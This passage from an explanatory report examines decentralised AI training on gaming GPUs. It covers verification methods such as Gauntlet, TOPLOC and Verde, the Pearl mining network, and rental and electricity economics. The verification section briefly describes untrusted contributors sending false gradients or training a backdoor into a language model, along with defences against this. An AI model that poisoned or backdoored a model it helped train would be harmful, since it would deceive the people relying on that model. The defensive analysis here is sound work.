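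Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, so the extra training may not have helped and may even have made the model worse. They say it is unclear whether the cause was decentralisation or methodological flaws that affect this kind of training more widely.

Decentralisation could have caused the problem because the nodes worked with slightly outdated versions of the model, or because Prime Intellect had to rely on results from machines it did not control. Centralised reinforcement learning also commonly uses answers from outdated versions, so the first explanation is unlikely unless the delays were unusually long.

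Another, simpler explanation is that Alibaba had already put QwQ-32B through extensive reinforcement learning, so the easy improvements were probably gone before Prime Intellect began. Small differences between reasoning models are also hard to measure. A popular mathematics test has only 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Repeating the training in a single data centre, with the same starting model, problems and settings, would settle the question. INTELLECT-2 shows that scattered machines can take part in reinforcement learning, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether the result is as good as a single data centre's.

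Nous Research has reported a better result with another form of post-training. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company says that it post-trained the model entirely on Psyche and that the model nearly matches, and sometimes beats, the older Hermes 4 70B at half the size. However, Hermes 4.3 started from a different base model, Seed-OSS-36B-Base, whose quality may account for much of the improvement. This run also relied on nodes in data centres.

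For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to centralised training. Epoch AI describes it as a larger run that combined fine-tuning on examples with asynchronous reinforcement learning, but does not give the company's reason for switching. Both methods benefit from a central cluster, because fine-tuning on examples requires the machines to exchange gradients, as in pre-training, and the trainer in reinforcement learning needs tightly linked chips anyway. A company that has rented enough chips in one place can also generate the answers there, which avoids slow downloads, machines dropping out and the work of checking strangers' results.

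Epoch AI sees INTELLECT-3's success as a step towards larger decentralised runs, because it used the same asynchronous approach as INTELLECT-2, and that approach suits slow connections. The success is also some evidence that the approach didn't cause INTELLECT-2's poor results. But Prime Intellect knew as much as anyone about training over the internet, and it still chose a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, its more ambitious model.

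## How does a network know that a stranger's machine did the work?

Anyone could check a winning nonce with very little computation, so an Ethereum miner had nothing to gain by sending a made-up one. There is no such test for a gradient, which is a list of billions of numbers, and a false one can look much like a real one. If a network pays for updates, a contributor can save electricity by sending random numbers, copying someone else's update, or registering one machine under several names. For inference, a contributor can run a smaller model than the network requested. Contributors can also overstate their hardware, though this gains them little if the network measures how fast results arrive, as Node-0 did. An attacker may have no interest in the money and try to ruin the model or train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

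A network can give the same job to a second machine and compare the results, but this at least doubles the cost, and the main attraction of this hardware is that it's cheap. Repeating a random sample of jobs costs less. If a network repeats 5% of jobs, a machine that always cheats has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 jobs unnoticed. But with a 5% risk of being caught on each job, cheating is still profitable unless the penalty is more than 19 times what each false result saves, so the network would have to hold a deposit or withhold pay. Someone who wants to damage the model may accept that loss.

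### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that do the same job correctly often produce slightly different numbers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get different totals. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a computer adds 1 to 256, it rounds the result back to 256, and the same happens when it adds another 1. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 258.

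A GPU splits long sums among thousands of processing units, and different types of GPU split them differently, which changes the rounding errors. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a single card can give different results if the data is arranged differently in its memory. Software versions can also affect the results. The differences start out tiny but can grow because each layer of the model builds on the one before. When a model is writing text, a rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely words it chooses, and the text that follows can then differ too.

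Comparing hashes, the usual shortcut for comparing large files, doesn't work here. A hash changes completely if a single bit changes, so it can't distinguish rounding differences from fraud. In a pool of mixed gaming cards, the checker must tolerate small differences, make every card add in the same order, or ignore the calculation and judge only the result.

### Scoring an update by its effect

Gauntlet, a system from the start-up Templar AI, judges the result. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own coin. A machine called a validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one contributor's update, and measures the loss again:

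score = loss before − loss after

A useful update gets a positive score, while random numbers usually do nothing or make the model worse. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet compares contributors only with others scored in the same round. It then turns these rankings into a long-term rating, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

In Templar's first public run, the validators could score only five contributors per round. If there were 100, each would be scored about once every 20 rounds. Validators cover more contributors with tests that need less computation. These tests check that a contributor's updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that a few of its parameters match the validator's. Each failure cuts one part of the contributor's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of that part.

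Scoring updates only by how much they reduce loss would reward people who copy good updates. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own data in every round and tests whether the update helps more on that data than on other text. A copied update normally fails this test because it was computed from someone else's data. Pay rises with the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score, which is meant to encourage someone with ten GPUs to combine them instead of registering as ten weak contributors.

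The run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, each time averaging the updates of the 15 highest-rated contributors. On three benchmarks, the model scored within half a point of one trained conventionally for the same number of updates. However, Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the contributors had used 100 to 200 billion tokens of text, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The run therefore shows that strangers' updates were useful, but not how efficiently the strangers produced them. *Covenant-72B* later used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large.

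A low loss on ordinary text doesn't rule out a backdoor, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring. A single bad update can also get through before its sender's rating falls. If nine machines send the value 1 and a tenth sends 1,000, the average is about 101. Robust averaging methods limit this damage, and the simplest, taking the median, would give 1. Many of the more sophisticated methods slow down training or add a lot of computation.

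Templar used a simpler defence. It scaled all 15 updates to the same overall size, averaged them, and kept only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moved by the same small amount. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of bad contributors and did no harm in simulations where everyone was honest, but they give no figures. The defence would offer much less protection against an attacker who submitted many of the 15 updates.

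Even with a good scoring rule, the network may not pay people according to their scores. Validators put up a deposit, or stake, and in the Templar run the validator with the largest stake chose the 15 contributors. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of network data and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while the network only weakly rewarded performance. This finding covers Bittensor as a whole, not Templar specifically.

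Gauntlet is a poor fit for the pipelines that train large models on gaming cards. It scores updates to a whole model, but a pipeline worker holds only a few layers. It also needs all copies of the model to match. When an earlier version let them drift apart, the team struggled to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the drift. In Node-0, copies drifted all the time. Robust averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects only the gradients, and a false activation goes straight to the next layer.

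Snewin calls Node-0's check on participants' code weak and says Pluralis should eventually add robust averaging and checks within each stage. For now, participants' work is hardest to verify on the networks that accept the smallest cards.

### Fingerprints for inference

In reinforcement learning, most contributors return text instead of gradients, which makes checking much easier. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking method developed mainly at Prime Intellect. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so storing all of them for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The contributor instead records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint.

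The checker runs the same model over the prompt and the finished answer, then compares the largest numbers from its own run with the fingerprint. The checker still needs a machine that can run the model, but it can process the whole text at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding mostly affects small ones.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, the checker accepted a fingerprint if no more than 38 of its 128 numbers differed in rough size and the finer differences were also small. When an A100 generated the text and RTX 4090s checked it, or the reverse, at most 19 numbers differed in rough size. Changing the software that computes attention raised the maximum to 28. Secretly altering the prompt, even with a short instruction to praise tacos, made at least 67 differ. The method made no errors in these experiments.

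Cryptography offers a stricter guarantee, a mathematical proof that the machine ran the right program. But Ong and colleagues calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days.

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A contributor could generate the answer with a smaller model and use the large one only to produce the fingerprint. This would matter a good deal in reinforcement learning, because training is supposed to use the large model's own attempts. Ong and colleagues also say that slight changes to a model's parameters are much harder to detect than a switch to a different model. Successive versions of a model in reinforcement learning differ only slightly, so a worker using a version that is too old might pass the check.

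### Recomputing one disputed operation

Verde, from Gensyn, can check training itself. At least two contributors do the same job and send a hash of the result. If the hashes match, the network accepts the result. If they don't, a referee finds the error as follows:

1. Both contributors send hashes of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint where they disagree. The contributors repeat the work just before it and save checkpoints more often, until the dispute is about a single training step.
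3. They send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. If they agree on what went into the operation but not on what came out, the referee recomputes it.

The referee does at most about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the contributors repeat less than 6% of the training. The method identifies the correct result as long as one contributor is honest. If all of them collude on the same false result, no dispute arises and the method doesn't detect the error.

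Verde works only if honest machines produce identical results, so Gensyn wrote software that makes every card add numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the software lengthened training by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on a T4. Since two contributors do every job, the total machine time is about 3.3 times that of an ordinary run on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. On an RTX 3090, Arun and colleagues tested only matrix multiplication, which took 60% to 70% longer for large matrices.

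These figures are for 32-bit numbers, which train more slowly than the usual 16-bit ones, and for jobs that run on one card. Gensyn has not yet extended the software to models split across several cards. Verde still needs far less computation than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues estimate require at least 10,000 times as much as the work they verify. But a ninefold cost, or even a threefold one, would use up most of the savings from cheap cards, so Verde makes more sense for occasional audits than for checking everything.

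### Can the card vouch for itself?

Hardware attestation avoids repeating the work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it has loaded, and the network checks the signature. The software runs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. This would expose false claims about hardware and make it harder to replace the training program with one that does less work. It wouldn't prove that the data was good, and the network would have to trust the manufacturer and trust that the chip can resist tampering by someone who has it at home.

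Gaming cards such as the RTX 3090 and 4090 lack the hardware protection that attestation requires, which Nvidia introduced for GPUs with the H100. The computer also needs a processor with similar protection, normally a server part. Attestation could therefore help in runs like INTELLECT-1, where every contributor supplied H100 servers, but not in Node-0. A program on an ordinary PC can check its own code, but the PC's owner can alter the check.

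### Why useful puzzles are hard to find

Proof of useful work is the idea that mining could perform calculations somebody needs, such as those used in AI. This is difficult because the network must be able to check answers with little computation, adjust the difficulty and keep producing new puzzles, while miners must not be able to prepare answers in advance or pick easy cases. Random hashing meets these conditions because nobody needs the answers. Useful jobs arrive irregularly and differ in size, and often the only way to check one is to do it again. Someone also has to establish that each job is real, because a miner who can invent jobs will invent easy ones.

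*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) credits an earlier survey by Hoffmann with identifying this conflict between easy checking and usefulness. It also cites Dikshit, Emami and colleagues, who reviewed more than 50 designs and concluded that they were less useful than expected.

Multiplying tables of numbers, the bulk of the work in AI, looks like a way out, because a checker can recompute a small piece of it. The Pearl network, launched in April 2026, uses such multiplications for mining:

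1. The miner chooses two tables of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and commits to them with a hash.
2. It adds noise calculated from that hash, so that choosing an easy table, such as one full of zeros, doesn't save any work.
3. It multiplies the noisy tables piece by piece and hashes the intermediate results.
4. If a hash meets the target, the miner submits a proof, and the network checks the committed numbers and recomputes the relevant piece.

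The design's inventors say the extra work is very small for large tables. A company that runs an AI model could therefore use the model's own tables and earn coins while running it. But Pearl doesn't check where the tables came from, and its example program fills them with random numbers.

### What Pearl's miners compute

Basu's preprint, not yet peer reviewed when it came out in June 2026, looked at what miners do with this freedom. Basu wrote a miner that multiplied random tables and did no AI work. AlphaPool, a group that combines its members' mining and shares the rewards, accepted 44 of the miner's results. This confirmed what Pearl's inventors say openly about the design, that miners choose their own tables.

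Basu then examined alpha-miner, the dominant mining program. Its file contained 4,803 readable pieces of text that Basu linked to mining and none that referred to common AI software. While running, it used at most 3.7 gigabytes of the card's memory and less than 30% of its memory bandwidth. A large language model normally takes 16 to 40 gigabytes and relies heavily on memory bandwidth. Programmers can hide references to AI software, as Basu acknowledges, and a small model could fit in 3.7 gigabytes, but the two findings together make it very likely that the program only mines.

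Basu collected data on 8,012 workers belonging to AlphaPool's 15 largest miners. Judging by their speed, about 96% were consumer cards, though the speed range for the RTX 3090 also includes the A100. All of them could have run some kind of AI inference. Basu estimates that the whole network was as fast as 320,000 RTX 3090s and drew 112 megawatts, and concludes that it produced "zero useful AI computation".

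The 320,000 figure is a conversion from the network's total speed, not a count of cards. The conversion uses about 75 trillion guesses per second for an RTX 3090, the bottom of the range that Basu gives for this class of card. At the top of the range, 120 trillion, the same total speed would equal 200,000 cards.

"Zero" also goes further than the evidence. The data on the 8,012 workers records their speed but not which program they ran. AlphaPool had about 21% of the network's mining power, and its members may not be typical. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), a Hashrate Index article, reports that Pearl's official pool accepts only H100 and H200 data-centre chips. Any miners who combined mining with real AI work would more likely be there than among the owners of gaming cards.

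The one known candidate is a service that Together AI (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, announced in May. The company offered it at a discount of more than 25%, financed by the expected value of Pearl coins. In the announcement, Pearl's chief executive, Omri Weinstein, says the coins are generated in parallel with the model's text. Basu calls the arrangement a financial subsidy and says that Together AI's GPUs do the inference separately from the mining network, but presents no measurements of those GPUs. If Weinstein is right, at least some Pearl mining came from work that customers wanted.

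The announcement doesn't answer Basu's criticism because it came out before the preprint. Tom's Hardware reported the findings in mid-June in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, which included no comment from either company. Basu expects Pearl to point to its planned marketplace for paid computing, but argues that future plans don't justify present claims.

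Philpot considers the Together AI service a genuine use of the design but agrees that nobody was paying for the great majority of the computation. That is a safer conclusion than saying nobody paid for any of it. It also fits the incentives. Basu estimates that running a model alongside the mining would cut mining speed by 10% to 30%, so a miner without a customer would lose money by running one.

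Pearl mining suits old mining hardware because it needs little main memory and no fast connection between cards. Owners can therefore earn money from such cards by mining Pearl, but for most of these cards it is just another coin to mine.

### Did Pearl make cheap cards more expensive to rent?

Basu also studied prices on the GPU marketplace vast.ai. After alpha-miner's public release in May 2026, rental prices of cheaper cards were on average 38% higher than before Pearl, and the share of these cards in use had risen from 57% to 94%. Prices of H100 and H200 chips rose by about 15%, which Basu attributes to general demand for AI. Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points of the cheaper cards' increase to Pearl.

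The timing suggests some effect on prices. The price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months and rose sharply within two weeks of the release. Mining was also profitable enough to attract renters. Philpot describes people renting gaming cards for well under a dollar an hour to mine, until competition roughly halved the estimated revenue from an RTX 5090 within weeks.

The 23-point figure is much less certain. It assumes that without Pearl, gaming cards and data-centre chips would have risen by the same percentage. People also mined Pearl on H100s, so some of the 15% may be due to Pearl, which would make the estimate too low. Other errors could make it too high. Basu says that Pearl's launch in about March gradually raised the use of RTX 3090s from 57% to 77%, but Philpot dates the launch to 27 April. If Philpot is right, part of that increase may have come before Pearl could be mined.

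The numbers in the preprint don't always agree either. The five price rises listed for individual cards average 49%, not 38%, and the rise for the RTX 3090 is 31% in one place and 90% in another. Basu replaced the first version's coin price of $0.21 with $0.76, which changed mining on an RTX 3090 from a heavy loss to roughly break-even. Some of the old results are still in the text.

Vast.ai is only one marketplace and can't represent the whole rental market. It had about 2,000 of these cheaper machines, and Basu estimates that 740 of them were used for mining. The network was equivalent to 320,000 cards, so most of the mining must have taken place elsewhere, on rented machines or on cards that miners owned.

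Basu puts the extra cost to renters at $600,000 a year. This assumes that 2,000 machines, each rented around the clock at $0.15 an hour, stay 23% more expensive all year. The evidence covers only a few weeks of mining with the public software. Most of the money would go to the cards' owners, but Basu counts all of it as a loss to society. The real losses are the electricity and the research that people couldn't afford to run.

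## Is it cheaper than renting a data centre?

Training a large model on gaming cards is usually no cheaper than renting a data centre. A gaming card rents for much less per hour than a data-centre chip, but it does much less work, and in 2026 the two often cost about the same per calculation. Gaming cards are clearly cheaper when owners lend cards they have already bought and charge little more than the cost of the electricity. They are also good value for jobs that depend more on memory speed than arithmetic, such as generating text.

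### Who rents out cards, and who gets the money

On Vast.ai, the marketplace where Pearl pushed up prices, independent owners called hosts rent out their machines at rates they set. They can offer fixed-price rentals on demand, discounted longer reservations, or interruptible rentals, which pause when someone else bids more. Renters who accept interruptions save 50% to 80%, according to the company's guide for hosts, *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026). On Akash, owners bid for each customer's job. Runpod publishes fixed prices. Salad uses consumer hardware and lists more than 60,000 cards active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. All these companies are sellers, so their figures are advertised prices, not independent measurements.

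Vast.ai says renters pay about 25% more than hosts earn, so a host gets about 80 cents of each dollar. Its *June 2024 Product Update* (2024) says a surcharge on renters replaced the fee it used to deduct from hosts' earnings. MiningBoard's *Vast.ai vs RunPod vs io.net* (2026), a comparison for card owners, puts the host's share at 85% on Vast.ai, 93% on Runpod and 80% on io.net. Smaller marketplaces charge similar or lower fees. QuickPod's *Platform Fee* lists a flat 20%, and Clore.ai's *Rent RTX 3090* lists 10% for on-demand rentals and 2.5% for interruptible ones, with the host paying half of the fee.

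io.net pays hosts in its own coin, so their income also depends on the coin's price. FAR Labs, a newer company that wants to run AI models on gaming PCs, bases owners' earnings partly on a monthly reward pool, according to a company-written article on HackerNoon. A network that pays hosts with newly issued coins can charge renters less than the work costs. People who buy the coin then cover the difference, and the low price lasts only as long as they keep buying. Together AI's discount, financed by Pearl coins, worked in a similar way. You can't tell from a listed price how large such a subsidy is.

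### The price of the same amount of arithmetic

To compare a gaming card with an H100, we need the peak speed of both. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for the SXM version of the H100, which is used in large servers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for networks in which many parameters are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use the shortcut, and Nvidia (2024) states in another edition of the data sheet that the speed is half as high without it, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. Vast.ai's page on the *RTX 4090* gives 165 trillion on the same basis. Nvidia's figures for the other cards are 71 trillion for the RTX 3090, 210 trillion for the RTX 5090 and 312 trillion for the A100.

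The hourly price of one H100-equivalent is then:

price per card × 989 ÷ the card's speed in trillion FLOP/s

On 31 May 2026, the median offer for an RTX 4090 on Vast.ai was $0.94 an hour, according to Basu. Matching an H100 would take six of them and cost $5.63 an hour, while the median H100 cost $4.18. The table repeats the calculation for other cards and for the prices Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed in November 2026. It also shows the cost of matching the H100's memory speed, using figures from Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026).

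| Card | Vast.ai median, May | To match an H100's arithmetic | To match its memory speed | Runpod, November | To match an H100's arithmetic | To match its memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.34 | $4.74 | $1.22 | $0.50 | $6.97 | $1.79 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.94 | $5.63 | $3.12 | $0.89 | $5.33 | $2.95 |
| RTX 5090 | $1.20 | $5.67 | $2.25 | $1.39 | $6.57 | $2.60 |
| A100 SXM | $1.14 | $3.62 | $1.87 | $2.19 | $6.95 | $3.60 |
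| H100 SXM | $4.18 | $4.18 | $4.18 | $4.39 | $4.39 | $4.39 |

All three gaming cards cost more than the H100 for the same amount of arithmetic in both months. The A100, another data-centre chip, was the cheapest chip for arithmetic on Vast.ai in May.

The Vast.ai medians are weak evidence, though. They cover only machines still on offer, and renters take the good offers first, so overpriced machines stay listed. The H100 median is also based on only ten offers. Vast.ai's guide for hosts, published in the same month, suggests lower prices for gaming cards. It puts typical earnings at $0.30 to $0.60 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $2.15 to $4.00 or more for an H100 or H200. With the 25% surcharge, an H100-equivalent of RTX 5090s would cost $1.77 to $3.54 an hour, about a third less than the $2.69 to $5.00 for the data-centre chips. The data-centre range is too high for a fair comparison because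 it includes the H200, which is more expensive than the H100.

The cheapest offers listed in CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing* in August were $1.92 an hour for an H100, $0.40 for an RTX 5090 and $0.33 for an RTX 4090. Per H100-equivalent, the RTX 5090 cost $1.89 and the RTX 4090 $1.98, almost the same as the H100 itself.

The answer also depends on timing. At the end of April, MiningBoard's *Rent RTX 3090* listed one on Vast.ai for $0.076 an hour, or about $1.06 per H100-equivalent, which was lower than any H100 offer Basu found a month later. By then the cheapest RTX 3090 cost $0.16, and the discount had disappeared after Pearl miners started renting the same cards.

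H100s have become more expensive to rent as well. In *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article for Akash, Narahari (2026) cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand capacity had effectively sold out. Rental prices for gaming cards rose too, so the cards did not become a bargain. In June, gpu-cost.pages.dev (2026) listed Runpod's H100 SXM at $3.29 an hour and its RTX 4090 at $0.69. By November, both prices had risen by about 30%.

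Some offers are cheap because they're risky. According to CCIR, a little-known price index, an RTX 4090 from a verified host on Vast.ai costs about twice as much as one from an unverified host. The H100 may not carry this premium.

### Which data centre?

The answer also depends on who rents out the H100. Narahari lists on-demand prices of $6.88 an hour at Amazon, about $11 at Google and more than $12 for Microsoft's large servers. A stack of RTX 4090s at $5.63 is cheaper than all three. But specialised AI clouds charge roughly $2.50 to $4 for an H100, and Akash's own average was $2.73 in early November. Most of the saving over Amazon therefore comes from choosing a cheaper seller, which a customer can do without giving up data-centre chips.

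Anyone planning a long training run can rent for less than the on-demand price. The median on-demand price for an H100 is $3.39 an hour, but a one-year commitment lowers it to about $2.44 and a three-year commitment to $1.73. Interruptible H100s cost about $1.60 to $1.80 an hour, and a training method that can handle machines dropping out can use them just as well as it uses gaming PCs.

### From peak speed to a finished model

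Pooled cards lose more of their peak speed in training than a cluster does. The best evidence is that Pluralis-8B trained at 63% of the speed of H100s.

Training INTELLECT-1, for example, would take about 42,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which cost $176,000 at the May median price. If a pool of RTX 4090s achieved 63% of that utilisation, or about 25% of its own peak speed, it would need about 400,000 card-hours, costing $376,000 at $0.94 each. The gap would be wider if the pool trained many copies of the model, because averaging them wastes some of the computation.

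To match the H100s, the RTX 4090s would have to rent for $0.44 an hour, less than half the May median. That is about what Vast.ai's cheapest RTX 4090 cost at the end of April, according to MiningBoard. But a customer could look for cheap H100s too. If H100s rented at August's lowest price of $1.92, the RTX 4090s would have to cost no more than $0.20. Salad advertised them from $0.18 in a press release, which is just low enough, but that price may apply only to its lowest-priority jobs.

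Pooling over the internet avoids the cost of fast links, but those links add little to the price of renting. Runpod charges $4.79 an hour for an H100 in a cluster of linked machines, 40 cents more than for one on its own. Its ready-made clusters contain only data-centre chips.

Consumer cards do better when they are all in one room and the model is small. The RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B ran at about 73% of their peak. At the May median prices, this would have made them cheaper than H100s running below about 54% of their peak, as many training runs do. A university lab with a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore be right to choose gaming cards. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that has to be split across many homes.

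### Why inference and fine-tuning are a better fit

The table's memory columns show a very different comparison from its arithmetic columns. When a model writes text for one user at a time, the chip has to read all the parameters for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. Matching an H100's memory speed with RTX 3090s cost $1.22 an hour in May, less than a third of the H100's price. All three gaming cards were cheaper than the H100 on this measure, on both platforms. If the model fits on one card, the machines don't need to exchange data while they work, and the customer loses one unfinished answer if a machine goes offline.

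The advantage shrinks for a busy service. A server that answers many users at once reads the parameters once for the whole group, so arithmetic speed matters more, and an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory leave room for bigger models and more users. Vast.ai's rental guide gives mixed advice. Its table recommends the L40S, H100 and H200 for language-model inference, but its description of the RTX 4090 praises that card for the same job.

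The guide recommends the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the A100 for fine-tuning smaller models, but only the H100 and newer data-centre chips for training large language models. Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than pre-training, and common methods train only a small set of added parameters, so they need much less memory for gradients and running averages. Fine-tuning can often be done on one card within hours. Vast.ai earns money on both kinds of hardware, so it has no obvious reason to steer customers away from gaming cards.

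FAR Labs and its competitor Evolving Edge are also aiming at this market. Tom's Hardware reports that both plan to run smaller open models. Neither is offering to train a large one.

### What an owner earns

An RTX 4090 that draws 400 watts around the clock uses 292 kilowatt-hours in a month. At $0.15 each, that costs about $44, or 6 cents an hour. Suppose the owner lists it on Vast.ai at August's lowest price of $0.33, and renters take it for 57% of the month, the share of cheaper cards in use before Pearl. The computer around the card draws another 100 watts all month because it has to stay online. The account looks like this:

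| One month with an RTX 4090 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Renters pay for 416 hours | $137 |
| Vast.ai's surcharge | −$27 |
| Electricity for the card while rented | −$25 |
| Electricity for the rest of the computer | −$11 |
| Left before wear | $74 |

Wear costs relatively little. An RTX 3090 cost $1,499 when it came out in 2020, and a used one sold for $800 to $1,300 in 2026, according to *NVIDIA RTX 3090* (2026) by Fluence, which rents out computing. An early buyer has lost only about $3 to $10 a month in value. A 5% yearly chance of breakdown on a $1,600 card would add about $7 a month. The owner keeps about $60 a month, or 14 cents per rented hour. FAR Labs claims that the steady load of inference is easier on a card than gaming. That's plausible, since repeated heating and cooling strains electronics, but the claim comes from a company recruiting card owners.

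The result depends heavily on the price of electricity. At $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the same owner would have $14 left before accounting for wear on the card, and would roughly break even. Old cards leave a smaller margin. The cheapest RTX 3090 rented for 7.6 cents an hour in April, and its owner would have received about 6 cents of that. A card drawing 350 watts uses more than 5 cents of electricity in an hour.

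Whether the owner makes a profit can also depend on the platform's share. A 2021 estimate put Salad's payout to owners at about 14 cents for every dollar customers spent. The estimate is unconfirmed, and Salad may pay far more now. But at that rate, the owner of an RTX 4090 that rents for $0.18 an hour would get 2.5 cents an hour, less than half the cost of the electricity. The owner needs at least a third of the customer's payment to cover the electricity.

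An Nvidia RTX 5090 costs $3000, according to TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU*. By Vast.ai's figures, the card earns $175 to $350 a month if it is rented 80% of the time, and electricity costs about $50 a month. Someone who bought the card to rent it out would recover its price in 10 to 24 months, not counting the cost of the computer. Vast.ai is trying to attract hosts, so its 80% figure may be optimistic.

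### When the card is already paid for

A gamer who already owns an RTX 4090 doesn't have to recover its price, so lending it costs only the electricity and a little wear. In the INTELLECT-1 example, the 400,000 card-hours would use about $24,000 worth of electricity, compared with $176,000 for rented H100s.

Only volunteers would lend their cards for free. Once a marketplace offers an owner 26 cents an hour for a card, volunteering it means turning down that money. A project can still get cheap computing from enthusiasts, as Folding@home did, but one that needs thousands of cards for months has to outbid the other people who want them.

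Mining is one of the competing uses, and it sets a minimum rent. An owner can mine whenever a card has no customer, and will refuse any rent that pays less than mining does. By Basu's figures, an RTX 4090 earned 0.88 Pearl coins an hour, worth $0.67 at a coin price of $0.76. A renter on Vast.ai would have had to pay $0.84 an hour to match that. An RTX 3090 earned about $0.20 an hour from mining, so the matching rent was $0.25.

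This floor is unreliable. In a test of about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, Basu received 1.25 coins for $5.70 in rental costs. At the prices paid, that is at most about a quarter of the earnings in the calculation, although the pool may have owed more than it had paid out. By August, someone was offering an RTX 4090 for $0.33, which makes no sense if mining still paid twice as much.

Without Pearl, there would be hardly any floor on rents. In May, MiningBoard put the income from Ethash at $0.0026 a day per million guesses per second. An RTX 3060 Ti mining Ethash would earn 16 cents a day and use about 54 cents of electricity at 150 watts. Its owner would be better off accepting almost any rent that covers the electricity.

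### Licences and card prices

Since the end of 2017, the licence for Nvidia's GeForce driver, the software that runs its cheap gaming cards, has excluded use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. A company can therefore fill a data centre with GeForce cards to mine cryptocurrency but can't use them there for AI. The restriction doesn't affect a gaming PC at home, but it's less clear whether a former mining warehouse counts as a data centre.

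The licence hasn't kept gaming cards out of the commercial market. HPC-AI's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 ALIVE ON CLOUD* advertises machines with two server processors and eight GeForce RTX 4090s, at $0.48 an hour per card. Runpod lists three GeForce models among its data-centre chips. Either Nvidia tolerates these offers or the sellers have an agreement with it. The licence probably matters more to the largest cloud companies, which depend on Nvidia for their data-centre chips and wouldn't want to risk a dispute over gaming cards.

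Card prices are the other limit on supply. The RTX 5090 costs $3,000, about 50% more than its launch price of $1,999. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. Gaming cards are still much cheaper to buy than data-centre chips. Narahari puts the price of a new PCIe H100, the version that fits an ordinary slot, at around $31,000. Its peak speed is about 756 trillion FLOP/s, which costs about $10,800 to match with new RTX 5090s and $8,500 to $13,900 with used RTX 3090s.

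Electricity gradually cancels out that saving. Matching the PCIe H100 takes nearly eleven RTX 3090s, which together draw about 3,700 watts, compared with 350 for the H100. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the difference comes to about $370 a month, so after four and a half years of continuous work the old cards would have cost as much as the H100. They would also need several computers. Used cards are still cheaper for someone who trains models only occasionally.

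### Is the hardware really idle?

Supporters point out that the cards already exist. A network of home PCs needs no new building or grid connection. FAR Labs' *Distributed compute for real-time inference* argues that new clusters take time to build, while gaming cards in millions of PCs are underused most of the time. According to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*, FAR Labs wants to use an estimated 3 billion idle GPUs to take some load off data centres. The argument was strongest in early 2026, when customers struggled to find H100s at any price.

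Pooling gaming cards takes more electricity than using a data centre for the same work. In the INTELLECT-1 example, the RTX 4090s would use about 160,000 kilowatt-hours and the H100s about 30,000, counting only the chips. Cooling would add to the data centre's total, but not enough to close a fivefold gap. Home users also usually pay more per kilowatt-hour than large industrial customers. Pooling would therefore make a power shortage worse, even though it can get around a shortage of data centres.

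Sceptics also doubt that the business works, and Tom's Hardware calls its profitability unproven. Part of the problem is that the owner decides when the PC is idle. FAR Labs promises to stop a job as soon as the owner starts using the PC, which is convenient for the owner but disrupts long jobs. Vast.ai's on-demand hosts, by contrast, must keep the machine available until the rental contract ends, and the setup guide has them install Linux. Few people would do that to a PC they play games on, so a typical Vast.ai host is probably someone who bought the cards to earn money from them, rather than a gamer with idle hours to sell, and has no reason to rent them out below the market price.

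## How much computing power could be pooled?

Independent owners could probably pool enough hardware to match a leading training run of 2023 or 2024, but not one of late 2026. Millions of suitable graphics cards exist, but it is hard to get enough owners to lend or rent them out at the same time, and the biggest data centres keep growing.

### Can decentralised training catch up?

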